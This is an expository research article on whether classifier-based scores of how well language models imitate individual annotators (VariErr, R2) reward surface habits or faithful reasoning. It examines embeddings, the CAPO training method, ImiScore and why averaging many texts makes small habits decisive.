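# Do classifier scores of human-likeness reward surface markers or faithful imitation of reasoning?

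## What is being imitated, and why the score is in doubt

In annotator simulation, a language model judges texts and explains its judgments as one particular person would. A model that could stand in for individual annotators would be useful because human explanations are costly to collect, and because people who label the same text often disagree for good reasons that are lost in a majority vote. To check whether the imitation has worked, some researchers give batches of the model's output to a classifier, a program trained on real examples to tell the annotators apart. The imitation scores well if the classifier assigns a batch to the intended person.

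But a classifier can identify a writer by surface habits, such as very short explanations or repeatedly starting sentences with "I", and a model can copy those habits without weighing evidence as that person does. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, raised this concern about their own metric. They trained small language models to imitate eight annotators, four on each of two tasks, and reported scores close to those of the annotators' own writing. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) addresses the same worry with a benchmark that asks a model to approach a research problem as a given author would, but in a field the author's earlier work does not cover, so that copying the author's style or favorite methods helps little.

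### People who label the same text differently

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels when each label is plausible. Labels may differ because the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, or several answers are correct. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold.

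A label records what someone decided but not why. For some datasets, annotators therefore also write a sentence explaining the label they chose. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, found that in about 13% of their items, annotators chose the same label but gave very different reasons for it.

One of the two datasets that Chen and colleagues used is VariErr, from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four annotators were given 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they assumed that the first sentence, the premise, was true and decided whether the second, the hypothesis, was then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in total.

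In one VariErr item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The four annotators used all three labels. Two chose neutral, one of them because "The maximum cost of newspaper preprints is not given in the context." Another chose contradiction, explaining that "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The fourth chose entailment and wrote only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper."

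The other dataset, R2, consists of 500 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) released it for a competition on learning from disagreement, in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Four annotators scored each pair from -5 (definitely not paraphrases) to 5 (definitely paraphrases) and added a short explanation. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" the scores were -1, -3, 5 and 4. A model that imitates one of these annotators has to give roughly the same score as that person and the same sort of reason for it.

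### How the imitation and the scoring work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained language model on examples of the desired output. Here the examples are one annotator's past labels and explanations, and each annotator gets a separate version of the model. Training raises the probability of every word the annotator wrote. The label, a stray quotation mark and the decisive piece of evidence all count toward the same training objective, which doesn't favor the annotator's reasoning over their habits.

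Chen and colleagues then add a further stage of their own, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO). It works on pairs of human responses to the same item: one from the target annotator, which the model should come to prefer, and one from somebody else. The other person's response is not a mistake. It is just less typical of the target. Write $z^+$ for the target's response, $z^-$ for the other one, and $r(z)$ for how much more probable the response $z$ has become, on a log scale, than it was under the SFT model. CAPO minimizes

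$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(z^+) - r(z^-)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. This is the loss of direct preference optimization, an existing method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. At the start the model is identical to the SFT model, both values of $r$ are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the model shifts probability toward the target's response relative to the other person's.

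For VariErr, both responses in a pair carry the same label, so the model cannot lower the loss just by learning which labels the target prefers. The responses differ only in their explanations, and those may differ just in wording. For example, the two annotators who labeled the newspaper item neutral both relied on the premise giving a low price but no maximum. A pair built from their explanations would teach the model little beyond a preference in phrasing. Other pairs contrast different reasons, but the loss does not distinguish between the two kinds of pair.

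The scoring starts from an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers have no agreed interpretation, and topic, label, length and phrasing can all affect them. Chen and colleagues embed the label together with the explanation, reduce the influence of the item's own content, and average the result over 20 texts before classification.

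The classifier itself is a logistic regression, which is about as simple as classifiers get. For each annotator $a$ it holds one weight per number in the embedding. It multiplies the embedding $x$ by those weights, adds everything up with a constant $b_a$, and converts the four totals into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_a \cdot x + b_a}}{\sum_{c} e^{w_c \cdot x + b_c}}$$

Training sets the classifier's weights to whatever values best separate the annotators. If traces of quotation marks separate them well, the weights will track quotation marks. The imitation scores come from the probability this classifier gives to the intended person.

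Chen and colleagues also compare countable features directly, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one distribution $q$ departs from another, $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_b p(b) \log \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

Suppose an annotator uses the first person in 30% of explanations and the model does so in 10%. The divergence is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9), or about 0.15. If the model also used the first person in 30%, the divergence would be zero, even if it did so on entirely the wrong items, because the divergence compares only overall frequencies.

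### Markers, label priors and reasoning

A classifier that recognizes an annotator could be responding to any of three things, and most likely responds to some mixture.

Surface markers are features that a program can count without understanding the text, such as length, quotation marks, first-person pronouns, and modal words like "could" and "might". In one VariErr item, almost nothing else varies between annotators' explanations. The hypothesis gives a phone number with the wrong area code, and all four annotators chose contradiction. Annotator 0 wrote "The number of Henry R. Wray mentioned in the statement is wrong." Annotator 3 wrote "wrong phone numbers." Both give the same evidence for the same conclusion, so a classifier that tells them apart is detecting wording.

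A person's label prior is how often they give each label across all items. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that annotator 2 chose neutral 59% of the time and annotator 3 chose it 44% of the time. The contrast is much larger in R2, where Chen and colleagues found that one annotator gave low scores to 59% of the pairs and another gave high scores to 79%. A model could learn such a preference and become more recognizable as that person without explaining anything the way that person does.

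An imitation can also copy a person's reasoning, meaning which evidence they use, what they infer from it, and how much proof they demand, whatever the wording. Hong and colleagues had a trained coder sort the VariErr explanations into eight categories from an earlier taxonomy, *LiTEx* (2025). The two most relevant here are "absence of mention", for explanations that point to something the premise leaves out, and "inferential knowledge", for those that use background knowledge to infer what the premise does not state. The table lists the shares of explanations in these categories beside typical wording from Chen and colleagues' profiles.

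| VariErr annotator | Neutral labels | Absence of mention | Inferential knowledge | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 44% | 14% | "context", "statement", "mention" |
| 1 | 56% | 38% | 18% | "not clear whether" |
| 2 | 59% | 28% | 30% | "could", "maybe", "we do not know" |
| 3 | 44% | 33% | 12% | "Irrelevant", "no info about" |

These figures suggest that there is individual reasoning to imitate, beyond what label choice explains. Across the dataset, explanations that point to missing information mostly go with the neutral label. Annotator 2 chose neutral most often but has the smallest share of such explanations; if label priors explained everything, that share should be the largest. This evidence is limited because the coder had only the written explanations to go on. A phrase like "not clear whether" probably makes it easier to file an explanation under absence of mention,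 so the categories are not fully independent of wording. A second coder who sorted 100 of the explanations mostly agreed with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but the same wording could have influenced both.

### When "could" is part of the argument

Surface markers and reasoning are hard to separate in the profiles, because the same sentences serve as evidence of both. Chen and colleagues describe annotator 2 as someone who keeps several compatible readings open instead of forcing one conclusion. They base this partly on the annotator's high rate of modal words and first-person phrasing.

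Annotator 2 wrote in one explanation, "The man could be grabbed by Jon, but also could slip from him." The argument is that both outcomes are possible, so removing the two instances of "could" would remove the argument. In another explanation, the same annotator wrote, "We do not know how often a Global Expo is held." Here "we do not know" seems to be a verbal habit, or close to one, because annotator 1 might have written that it is not clear how often one is held and given the same reason.

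Annotators can also use the same word for different purposes. In another VariErr item, an author begins a study with some hunches about agency management and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Annotator 2 chose neutral and, unusually, used no modal word: "The judgment of the hunches is not given in the context." Annotator 3 wrote that the hunches "could be realistic", citing the potential evidence, and chose contradiction. Annotator 2 tends to use "could" to leave a question open, whereas annotator 3 applied a different standard of proof, treating the mere possibility as enough to reject the hypothesis. A count of modal words would make the two annotators look more alike on an item where they reasoned differently.

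Annotator 3's one-word explanation "Irrelevant." causes the opposite difficulty. It is a strong marker and reports a judgment about the evidence, but it gives no intermediate step to check. A model that produces "Irrelevant." on the right items has matched everything annotator 3 wrote, but readers cannot tell from the text whether the model reached that judgment in a similar way.

Whether a given "could" is only stylistic depends on the sentence, the item and the person, so nobody can list the style words in advance and treat the rest as reasoning.

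### What an imitation can be faithful to

The answer also depends on what "faithful" means. In the strongest sense, the model reaches its decision by the same mental process as the person. These datasets cannot support that claim, because they contain only what people wrote. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labeling, treats VariErr's explanations as capturing reasoning at the moment of labeling rather than later rationalization. The timing helps, as does having the same person give both the label and the explanation. But the dataset would look the same if someone chose a label on instinct and thought of the justification ten seconds later.

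The annotators did not always agree with their own reasons later, either. At least a month after the first round, Weber-Genzel and colleagues showed them all the explanations for each item, without names, and asked whether each one made sense for its label. Annotators endorsed 88.6% of their own explanations. In the newspaper item, everyone rejected "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", including the person who had written it to support entailment. The person who had chosen contradiction also rejected their own explanation, although two other annotators found it sensible. A model trained to reproduce such explanations is imitating reasons that the people who wrote them later rejected.

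A narrower, workable meaning of faithful imitation is fidelity to a person's stated reasons. On an unseen item, a faithful model would cite the evidence that person would have cited, draw the same inference, and stop at the same point, even if it used other words. This standard is still demanding, and a classifier score does not directly measure whether a model meets it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that group-level scores may reward easily detected markers "rather than faithful reasoning imitation", and they treat the scores as diagnostics, not as the truth about imitation. They propose two stronger tests. The first retrains the classifier after removing explicit markers such as length, first-person pronouns, modal words and direct quotation. The second compares the features of human and generated explanations within the same label, so that a model gets no credit for matching label priors.

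The second proposal is fairly straightforward, since anyone can see which label a response carries. The first would be hard to interpret for annotator 2, because removing modal words removes both the tic and the argument. If annotator 2 then became harder to recognize, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the classifier had been using the tic or the argument.

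## How a group-level classifier scores imitation

The simplest way to score an imitation would be to compare each generated explanation with what the person wrote about the same item. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced measures that do this for summaries by counting the words, word pairs and word sequences that a machine's text shares with a human's. Chen and colleagues report one of these measures, ROUGE-L, but their training methods score nearly the same on it. On VariErr, one of their models scored 0.283 after SFT and 0.281 after CAPO.

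Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether two people reasoned alike. In the phone-number item, annotators 0 and 3 gave the same reason with almost no words in common. Two annotators who repeat the premise will share many words even if they draw opposite conclusions from it.

Measures built for style are also unreliable on single texts. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a range of measures could identify which of two candidate texts of the same genre was by the same author as a reference text. ROUGE-L was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An embedding designed to capture style did about as well, and the language model gpt-4.1 reached 81%. Most of those texts were hundreds of words long, whereas an annotator's explanation is usually a sentence.

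Authorship research often uses a classifier to decide whose writing an imitation resembles. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) scored imitations of everyday writers this way and found that models did better with five writing samples in the prompt than with none. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to batches of texts.

### Taking the item out of the embedding

The embeddings come from Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a public model that turns a text into 768 numbers. Its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts, such as questions and their answers, to match each text with its partner. This training favors embeddings that capture what a text is about. That is a problem here because all four explanations of the newspaper item concern the price of preprints, so they get similar embeddings whoever wrote them.

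The most direct approach is to embed everything together: the input (premise and hypothesis), the label and the explanation. Chen and colleagues call this embedding $E_1$. To reduce the influence of topic, they also embed the input alone, as $E_0$, and the label with the explanation, as $E_2$. They scale both to length 1 and remove from $E_2$ whatever points in the direction of $E_0$:

$$E_4 = \text{norm}\big(E_2 - (E_2 \cdot E_0)\,E_0\big)$$

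The product $E_2 \cdot E_0$ measures how closely the response's embedding aligns with the input's, and "norm" rescales the vector left after the subtraction to length 1. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with $E_0 = (1, 0)$ and $E_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The product is 0.6, so the formula subtracts (0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8), which has no component in the input's direction and rescales to (0, 1).

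Plain subtraction, $E_3 = \text{norm}(E_2 - E_0)$, works less well. In the same example it gives (−0.4, 0.8) before rescaling, so the input is still there with its sign reversed.

Chen and colleagues tested how much information about the input each version retains. They fitted a linear regression to reconstruct $E_0$ from the other embedding, then scored it on held-out items. An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average input. On VariErr, R² was 0.499 for $E_1$, 0.180 for $E_2$, 0.324 for $E_3$ and 0.045 for $E_4$. On the R2 data, it was already only 0.035 for $E_2$, and removing the aligned part lowered it just to 0.030. Perhaps this is because some R2 explanations, such as "The same topic.", hardly mention the questions.

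$E_4$ may still contain content when R² is low, because the test covers only what a linear regression can recover. Chen and colleagues note that information about the input may remain in other forms.

Removing the topic probably also removes some trace of how a person reasons. Part of that reasoning is choosing which evidence to use from a premise, and a response that cites the premise's price tends to reveal which premise it is about. The remaining signal more likely reflects what the person does regardless of the item, which could be a general approach, such as looking for missing information, or a habit of phrasing.

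### Averaging a batch of texts

A single $E_4$ vector is still weak evidence of who wrote the text. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $m$ texts by the same annotator on different items, average their vectors, and rescale the average to length 1. Averaging is meant to partly cancel the topics, which vary between texts, while preserving the annotator's recurring habits. They then train a logistic regression to identify the annotator from the resulting vector.

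They trained the classifier on half of the items and tested it on the other half to find out how large $m$ must be. The table shows the share of test groups that the classifier assigned to the right annotator. Guessing would give 25%.

| Texts per group ($m$) | VariErr, $E_1$ | VariErr, $E_2$ | VariErr, $E_4$ | R2, $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 98.8% |
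| 10 | 70.9% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 93.3% | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 83.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 100% |

The classifier can easily tell the R2 annotators apart from a single response, but on VariErr it needs a batch. Most of the gain over $E_1$ comes from leaving the input out of the embedded text. Moving from $E_2$ to $E_4$ helps a little with single texts, but the benefit is gone by groups of 20.

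These percentages rest on less evidence than the number of groups suggests, because the groups are far from independent. Each VariErr annotator had about 230 test texts, from which Chen and colleagues drew 160 groups of 20, so each text appears in roughly 14 groups on average.

Averaging also discards the link between a response and its item. If a model wrote 20 responses in an annotator's manner but attached every one to the wrong item, the average of the $E_2$ vectors would be the same as if each response were attached to the right one. The average of the $E_4$ vectors would change only because the removal step would use different inputs. The group vector might therefore hardly change, even though the person's reasoning about each item would be gone.

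### From a probability to an imitation score

To score imitation, Chen and colleagues train the classifier on groups of 20 human texts and apply it to groups of 20 generated ones. GC confidence is the average probability the classifier assigns to the intended annotator. They prefer this to accuracy because several methods can reach high accuracy while their probabilities still differ.

A model that ignores whom it is supposed to imitate writes the same kind of text for all four targets. Its GC confidence is about 0.25 whatever it writes, because the classifier's four probabilities sum to 1 and so average 0.25.

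Higher values are harder to interpret on their own. Logistic regression has a setting that limits the size of its weights, and larger weights push probabilities toward 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues keep this setting fixed so that confidence values are comparable, but a different setting would have given different values for the same texts. A GC confidence of 0.95 therefore shouldn't be read as a 95% chance that the person wrote the batch.

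ImiScore puts the confidence on a scale with two reference points. Write $P_a$ for the average probability of annotator $a$, $M_a$ for the model's outputs aimed at $a$, $M_{\neg a}$ for its outputs aimed at the other annotators, and $H_a$ for the annotator's own texts:

$$\text{ImiScore}(a) = \frac{P_a(M_a) - P_a(M_{\neg a})}{P_a(H_a) - P_a(M_{\neg a})}$$

Suppose the classifier assigns annotator 2 an average probability of 0.80 for outputs meant to imitate annotator 2, 0.07 for outputs meant to imitate the other annotators, and 0.95 for annotator 2's own texts. The score is (0.80 − 0.07) / (0.95 − 0.07), or 0.83. If the probability for the imitations of annotator 2 rises to 0.98, the score becomes 1.03, because that probability is now higher than the one for the annotator's own texts.

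The score can rise because outputs meant to imitate a person become more recognizable as that person's, or because outputs meant to imitate other people become less so. Chen and colleagues measured both effects when comparing SFT with CAPO, for two models on two datasets. CAPO reduced the probability assigned to the wrong annotator in all four cases, though sometimes by very little, and raised the target annotator's probability in three. The probabilities in this comparison are lower than in the main results (0.703 against 0.845 for the same SFT model in one case), so only the directions of these changes apply to the main results.

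ImiScore becomes unreliable when a model writes in much the same style for everyone and that style happens to resemble one annotator's. For example, outputs aimed at other people might already score 0.93 for annotator 3, while outputs aimed at annotator 3 score 0.96 and the annotator's own texts score 0.95. Annotator 3's ImiScore is then (0.96 − 0.93) / (0.95 − 0.93), or 1.5. If the other three annotators' ImiScores are about zero, the average is still nearly 0.4, even though GC confidence is close to chance.

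Something like this probably happened with one of the prompted models, which has a GC confidence of 0.260 on VariErr and an ImiScore of 0.432. GC confidence is a safer measure than ImiScore for weak imitations.

### What the models scored

Chen and colleagues trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. For comparison, they also tried to make the models imitate annotators by prompting alone. The base prompt identifies an annotator only by number. The fullest prompt adds 50 of the annotator's past responses and a profile that the model wrote from 50 such responses. They gave the same prompts to two much larger models without training them.

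Accuracy in the table is the share of items on which the model chose the target annotator's own label or, for R2, exact score.

| Model and method | VariErr accuracy | VariErr GC confidence | VariErr ImiScore | R2 accuracy | R2 GC confidence | R2 ImiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base prompt | 0.472 | 0.239 | −0.034 | 0.292 | 0.248 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B, profile and examples | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.528 | 0.415 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
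| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 0.638 | 0.845 | 0.859 | 0.450 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-4B, CAPO | 0.627 | 0.867 | 0.888 | 0.455 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base prompt | 0.315 | 0.258 | 0.023 | 0.207 | 0.255 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, profile and examples | 0.412 | 0.260 | 0.432 | 0.273 | 0.858 | 0.865 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.512 | 0.909 | 0.946 | 0.450 | 0.963 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CAPO | 0.512 | 0.924 | 0.964 | 0.460 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
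| Llama-3.1-70B, profile and examples | 0.610 | 0.725 | 0.687 | 0.398 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-235B, profile and examples | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.430 | 0.971 | 0.981 |

On VariErr, the models that are easiest to recognize are not the ones that best predict the annotator's label. Qwen3-235B has the highest accuracy in the table but a GC confidence of only 0.542. Llama-3.2-3B after CAPO gets barely half the labels right, yet the classifier identifies its intended annotator with a confidence of 0.924. That model must therefore be recognizable for some reason other than deciding individual items as the person would.

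Chen and colleagues also trained a single version of the model on all the annotators' responses and named the target annotator in the prompt, instead of training a separate version for each annotator. For Qwen3-4B, VariErr accuracy was almost unchanged at 0.632, but GC confidence fell to 0.312. The annotators agree on many items, so a model can predict each person's labels fairly well without writing like any of them.

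On R2, prompting alone gets close to the trained models. Qwen3-4B prompted with a profile and examples has higher GC confidence than after SFT, although its exact scores are less accurate. A model seems to need little more than 50 examples to copy the R2 annotators' recognizable habits.

The VariErr figures for prompting are less dependable because they vary widely with the number of examples in the prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B with a profile and examples, GC confidence was 0.61 with three examples, 0.07 with five and 0.50 with ten. Qwen3-4B reached 0.64 with ten examples but only 0.49 with the 50 used in the table. So the table understates what the small models can do with a well-chosen prompt. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model could imitate someone from a prompt.

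CAPO's advantage over SFT is small. Chen and colleagues recomputed ImiScore 1,000 times, each time resampling the 100 test items. For Qwen3-4B on VariErr, the score averaged 0.864 for SFT (95% interval 0.795 to 0.936) and 0.893 for CAPO (0.823 to 0.969). The evidence for an advantage is stronger on R2, where CAPO failed to beat SFT in only about 2% of the resamples for either model.

A separate language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also attributed responses one at a time. It received a generated response along with the four human responses to the same item, and picked the human response that the generated one most resembled. On VariErr, it chose the intended annotator for 33% of the CAPO outputs from Qwen3-4B and 30% of those from Llama-3.2-3B, where chance is 25%. On R2, it did so for 56% and 53%. Outputs that seem easy to identify in batches of 20 are thus hard to attribute individually, at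 least on VariErr.

### The label in the text and the test set in the classifier

The embedded text includes the label, such as the word "neutral" or a score of 5, and removing the input's direction doesn't remove it. The average of 20 responses therefore roughly reflects how often each label appears in the batch, so part of a high score may come from label priors.

Chen and colleagues also train the final classifier on all the human texts, including those for the test items. They use a different classifier, trained only on the training split, to choose between versions of a model during CAPO. The test texts therefore don't affect that choice, but they do affect the human level against which ImiScore measures the models. On VariErr, the final classifier gives the annotators' test texts a confidence of 0.951, while the one trained without them gives 0.889. On R2, the figures are 0.991 and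 0.990.

Some of the VariErr increase may be legitimate, because the final classifier learns from 500 items instead of 300. Scores for generated texts also rise, but by less. After SFT, Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.873 with the classifier trained only on the training split, very close to the human 0.889, and 0.909 with the final one, further below the human 0.951. If anything, including the test texts in training makes the imitations look slightly worse relative to the humans. It doesn't change the order of SFT and CAPO for either model. MaiNLP's *CAPO* repository contains the code and the models' outputs, so other researchers can rescore them with their own classifier.

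### What the average and the embedding leave out

Other measures compare whole collections of texts without identifying who wrote each one. The best known, *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), embeds human and machine texts, sorts them into clusters, and compares how often each kind of text falls into each cluster. The score is 1 if the two distributions match. It drops if the machine writes things that people rarely write, or if it doesn't cover the range of things that people do write.

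The group classifier doesn't check for variety, because it uses only the average. A model that repeated an annotator's most typical explanation for every item could produce an average that is easy to recognize. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CAPO might make outputs more repetitive, and recommend reporting diversity measures alongside the imitation scores.

MAUVE would be hard to apply here, however, because it needs far more text than the 100 test items each annotator has. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts for each setting, and even that may not be enough. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that for one model and dataset, the score still had not settled at that size.

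Experience with MAUVE also suggests that the choice of embedding matters more than the method of comparing embeddings. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, edited human passages either to introduce contradictions or to paraphrase them harmlessly. With embeddings from GPT-2, an early language model, MAUVE's underlying measure shifted about equally for both, by 27.6 and 27.3 on a standardized scale. When they used embeddings from a larger model prompted to attend to coherence, MAUVE's own method of comparison detected all nine kinds of damage they tested, including contradictions.

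The annotator classifier also depends on what its embedding captures. If the embedding represents two explanations alike, no logistic regression can separate them, even if their arguments are very different. But wording is often enough to identify an author. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that simple word frequencies identified authors about as accurately as a neural embedding did.

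## Why averaging many texts makes small habits decisive

On VariErr, the classifier's accuracy rises from 57% for a single explanation to 92% for a group of 20. Averaging makes any consistent difference between two people easier to detect, including differences too small to notice in a single text, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that a group of explanations reveals something deeper about a person than one can.

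### The square-root law

Suppose one annotator's explanations average 12 words and another's average 14, each with a standard deviation of 4 words. The gap is then half a standard deviation. The best way to guess who wrote a single explanation from its length is to pick the second annotator if it has more than 13 words. If lengths follow a normal distribution, that guess is right only 60% of the time.

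Now take the average length of $m$ independent explanations by the same person. Write $\mu$ for that person's long-run average and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a single explanation:

$$E[\bar{x}_m] = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_m) = \frac{m\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Averaging $m$ explanations leaves the expected length unchanged but divides the variance around it by $m$, because long and short explanations partly cancel. With 20 explanations, the standard deviation drops from 4 words to about 0.9. The annotators' expected lengths still differ by two words, which is now 2.2 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

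In general, a gap of $d$ standard deviations becomes $d\sqrt{m}$, and the rule is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. For a gap of half a standard deviation, this gives 60% for one text, 87% for 20 and 96% for 50. Any gap becomes decisive eventually, though a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would need about 1,100 texts to reach 95%, more than either dataset has per annotator.

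A classifier can also combine habits. Four independent habits that each differ by half a standard deviation work together like one that differs by a full standard deviation, and 20 texts then give 99% accuracy. The gain is smaller in practice because real habits overlap. For example, an explanation with more words usually has more characters.

A single long text works somewhat like a batch because it contains many instances of a habit. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) identified writers by how they use function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little content. With ten candidate authors, its accuracy was 94.5% on long texts and 70.0% on short ones.

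The law assumes that the texts in a group are independent. When they resemble each other for other reasons, less of their random variation cancels and averaging helps less, as Brand, Bradley and colleagues found in simulations of psychology experiments. Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) had a similar problem in *Git Blame Who?* when identifying programmers from short code fragments. Merging neighboring fragments improved accuracy somewhat, but merging fragments at random improved it far more. Chen and colleagues draw their groups at random across items, so the law should apply reasonably well to their classifier.

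### How strong the annotators' habits are

Chen and colleagues counted 20 features of each explanation, including its length and its rate of modal words. For each feature, they calculated eta squared ($\eta^2$), the share of the variation between explanations that is associated with who wrote them. It is 0 if all the annotators have the same average, and 1 if the annotators differ but each one's explanations all have the same value. Averaged over the features, $\eta^2$ was 3.85% on VariErr and 12.9% on R2.

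Some difference between annotators would arise by chance, so Chen and colleagues ran a permutation test. Within each item, they shuffled the annotators' names across the responses. "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", for example, might go to any of the four people who explained the newspaper item. This leaves each item's responses unchanged but breaks the link between one person's responses to different items. They repeated the shuffle 5,000 times and recalculated $\eta^2$ each time.

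The shuffled data gave an average $\eta^2$ of 0.65% on VariErr and 0.75% on R2. The reported p-value, 0.0002, is the smallest that 5,000 shuffles can produce, so no shuffle matched the real figure on either dataset. After correction for multiple testing, 15 of the 20 features differed significantly between annotators on VariErr, and 18 on R2.

These annotators therefore have stable habits that differences between items cannot explain. But the test doesn't show that the group classifier uses those habits, because the classifier receives embeddings rather than counts. It also doesn't separate style from label choice, because each explanation keeps its label during the shuffle. An annotator who often chooses neutral, and therefore often writes that something is "not mentioned", would show a stable habit of negation.

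An average share of 3.85% is small, but it can matter when the effect accumulates over many texts. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, made a similar calculation for baseball and found that differences in batting skill explain about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a major league player gets a hit in a single at-bat. When he asked psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%. Abelson argued that skill still matters because its effects accumulate over a season. In a draft reply, the biostatistician James Hanley calculated that skill accounts for 55% of the variance in batting averages over 400 at-bats.

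People commonly vary more from one occasion to the next than they differ from one another. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) found this in every dataset they reanalyzed in *Power Contours*, across eight kinds of psychology and neuroscience experiment. In one that measured how much a misleading cue slowed people's reactions, the standard deviation was 151 milliseconds within a person and 41 between people.

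The formula behind the baseball figure also works for explanations. Averaging $m$ texts divides the variation within each person by $m$ and leaves the variation between people alone, so the share that goes with the annotator becomes

$$\frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2 + (1 - \eta^2)/m}$$

For averages of 20 texts, this share is about 44% on VariErr and 75% on R2. Chen and colleagues don't report these figures, which come from putting their average $\eta^2$ values into the formula. Subtracting the chance level first would lower them to about 40% and 74%. The figures are also slightly too high as averages over the 20 features, because the formula favors weak features more than strong ones.

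The example with 12 and 14 words is realistic, judging by the same $\eta^2$ values. Its difference of half a standard deviation lies between those of the two datasets: for a feature with the average $\eta^2$, two annotators typically differ by about a third of a standard deviation on VariErr and about 0.6 on R2.

### Reasoning habits grow at the same rate

The derivation applies to habits of reasoning as well as superficial ones. Hong and colleagues' coder found that annotator 0 pointed to missing information in 44% of VariErr explanations and annotator 2 in 28%. A classifier that detected this habit perfectly, and nothing else, would tell the two annotators apart 58% of the time from one explanation, about 77% from 20 and about 88% from 50.

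We would therefore expect a high group score whether a model had copied someone's typical way of reasoning or their typical length and phrasing, so the score alone doesn't favor either explanation.

Markers may still have an advantage, for a reason separate from the square-root law. Averaging strengthens only what recurs in the same form, and a quotation mark probably changes an embedding in much the same way whatever the item is about. A strict standard of proof can produce different explanations for different items. Someone might write that one premise doesn't give a price, and that the general claim in another doesn't cover the case in the hypothesis. If the embeddings of those two explanations have little in common, much of the signal from the person's reasoning averages out.

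### Why near-perfect accuracy hides a marker's contribution

On both datasets, the classifier that Chen and colleagues use for their final scores assigned all 100 test groups of 20 human texts to the right annotator. The version trained without the test items was right for 99 of 100 groups on VariErr and all 100 on R2. Accuracy this high can't rise much, and it may hardly fall when the classifier loses something important.

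Suppose two annotators differ by one standard deviation in each of two independent habits. One is a marker, such as length, and the other is a way of reasoning. The table shows how often an ideal classifier would tell the annotators apart when both habits are present and when a researcher has removed the marker.

| Texts per group ($m$) | Both habits | Marker removed | Loss in percentage points |
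|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 80.7% | 8.3 |
| 5 | 94.3% | 86.8% | 7.5 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

With groups of 20 texts, removing the marker makes the classifier misclassify about one more group in 100. A researcher could easily conclude that the marker hardly mattered, although it was exactly as informative as the reasoning habit. Removing the reasoning habit instead would have the same small effect, and the researcher could then wrongly conclude that the reasoning habit hardly mattered.

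GC confidence can fall even when accuracy doesn't, but it can't exceed 1, and human texts already score close to 1 on both datasets.

Near-perfect scores from detectors of machine-written text can be misleading. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined scientific texts on which detectors score almost perfectly. They found that on several of the datasets, much of the apparent ease of detection came from formatting. Human texts had kept the line breaks from their PDF files, whereas generated texts were single blocks. When they re-wrapped machine-written abstracts without changing a word, one public detector reversed 20% to 27% of its correct decisions.

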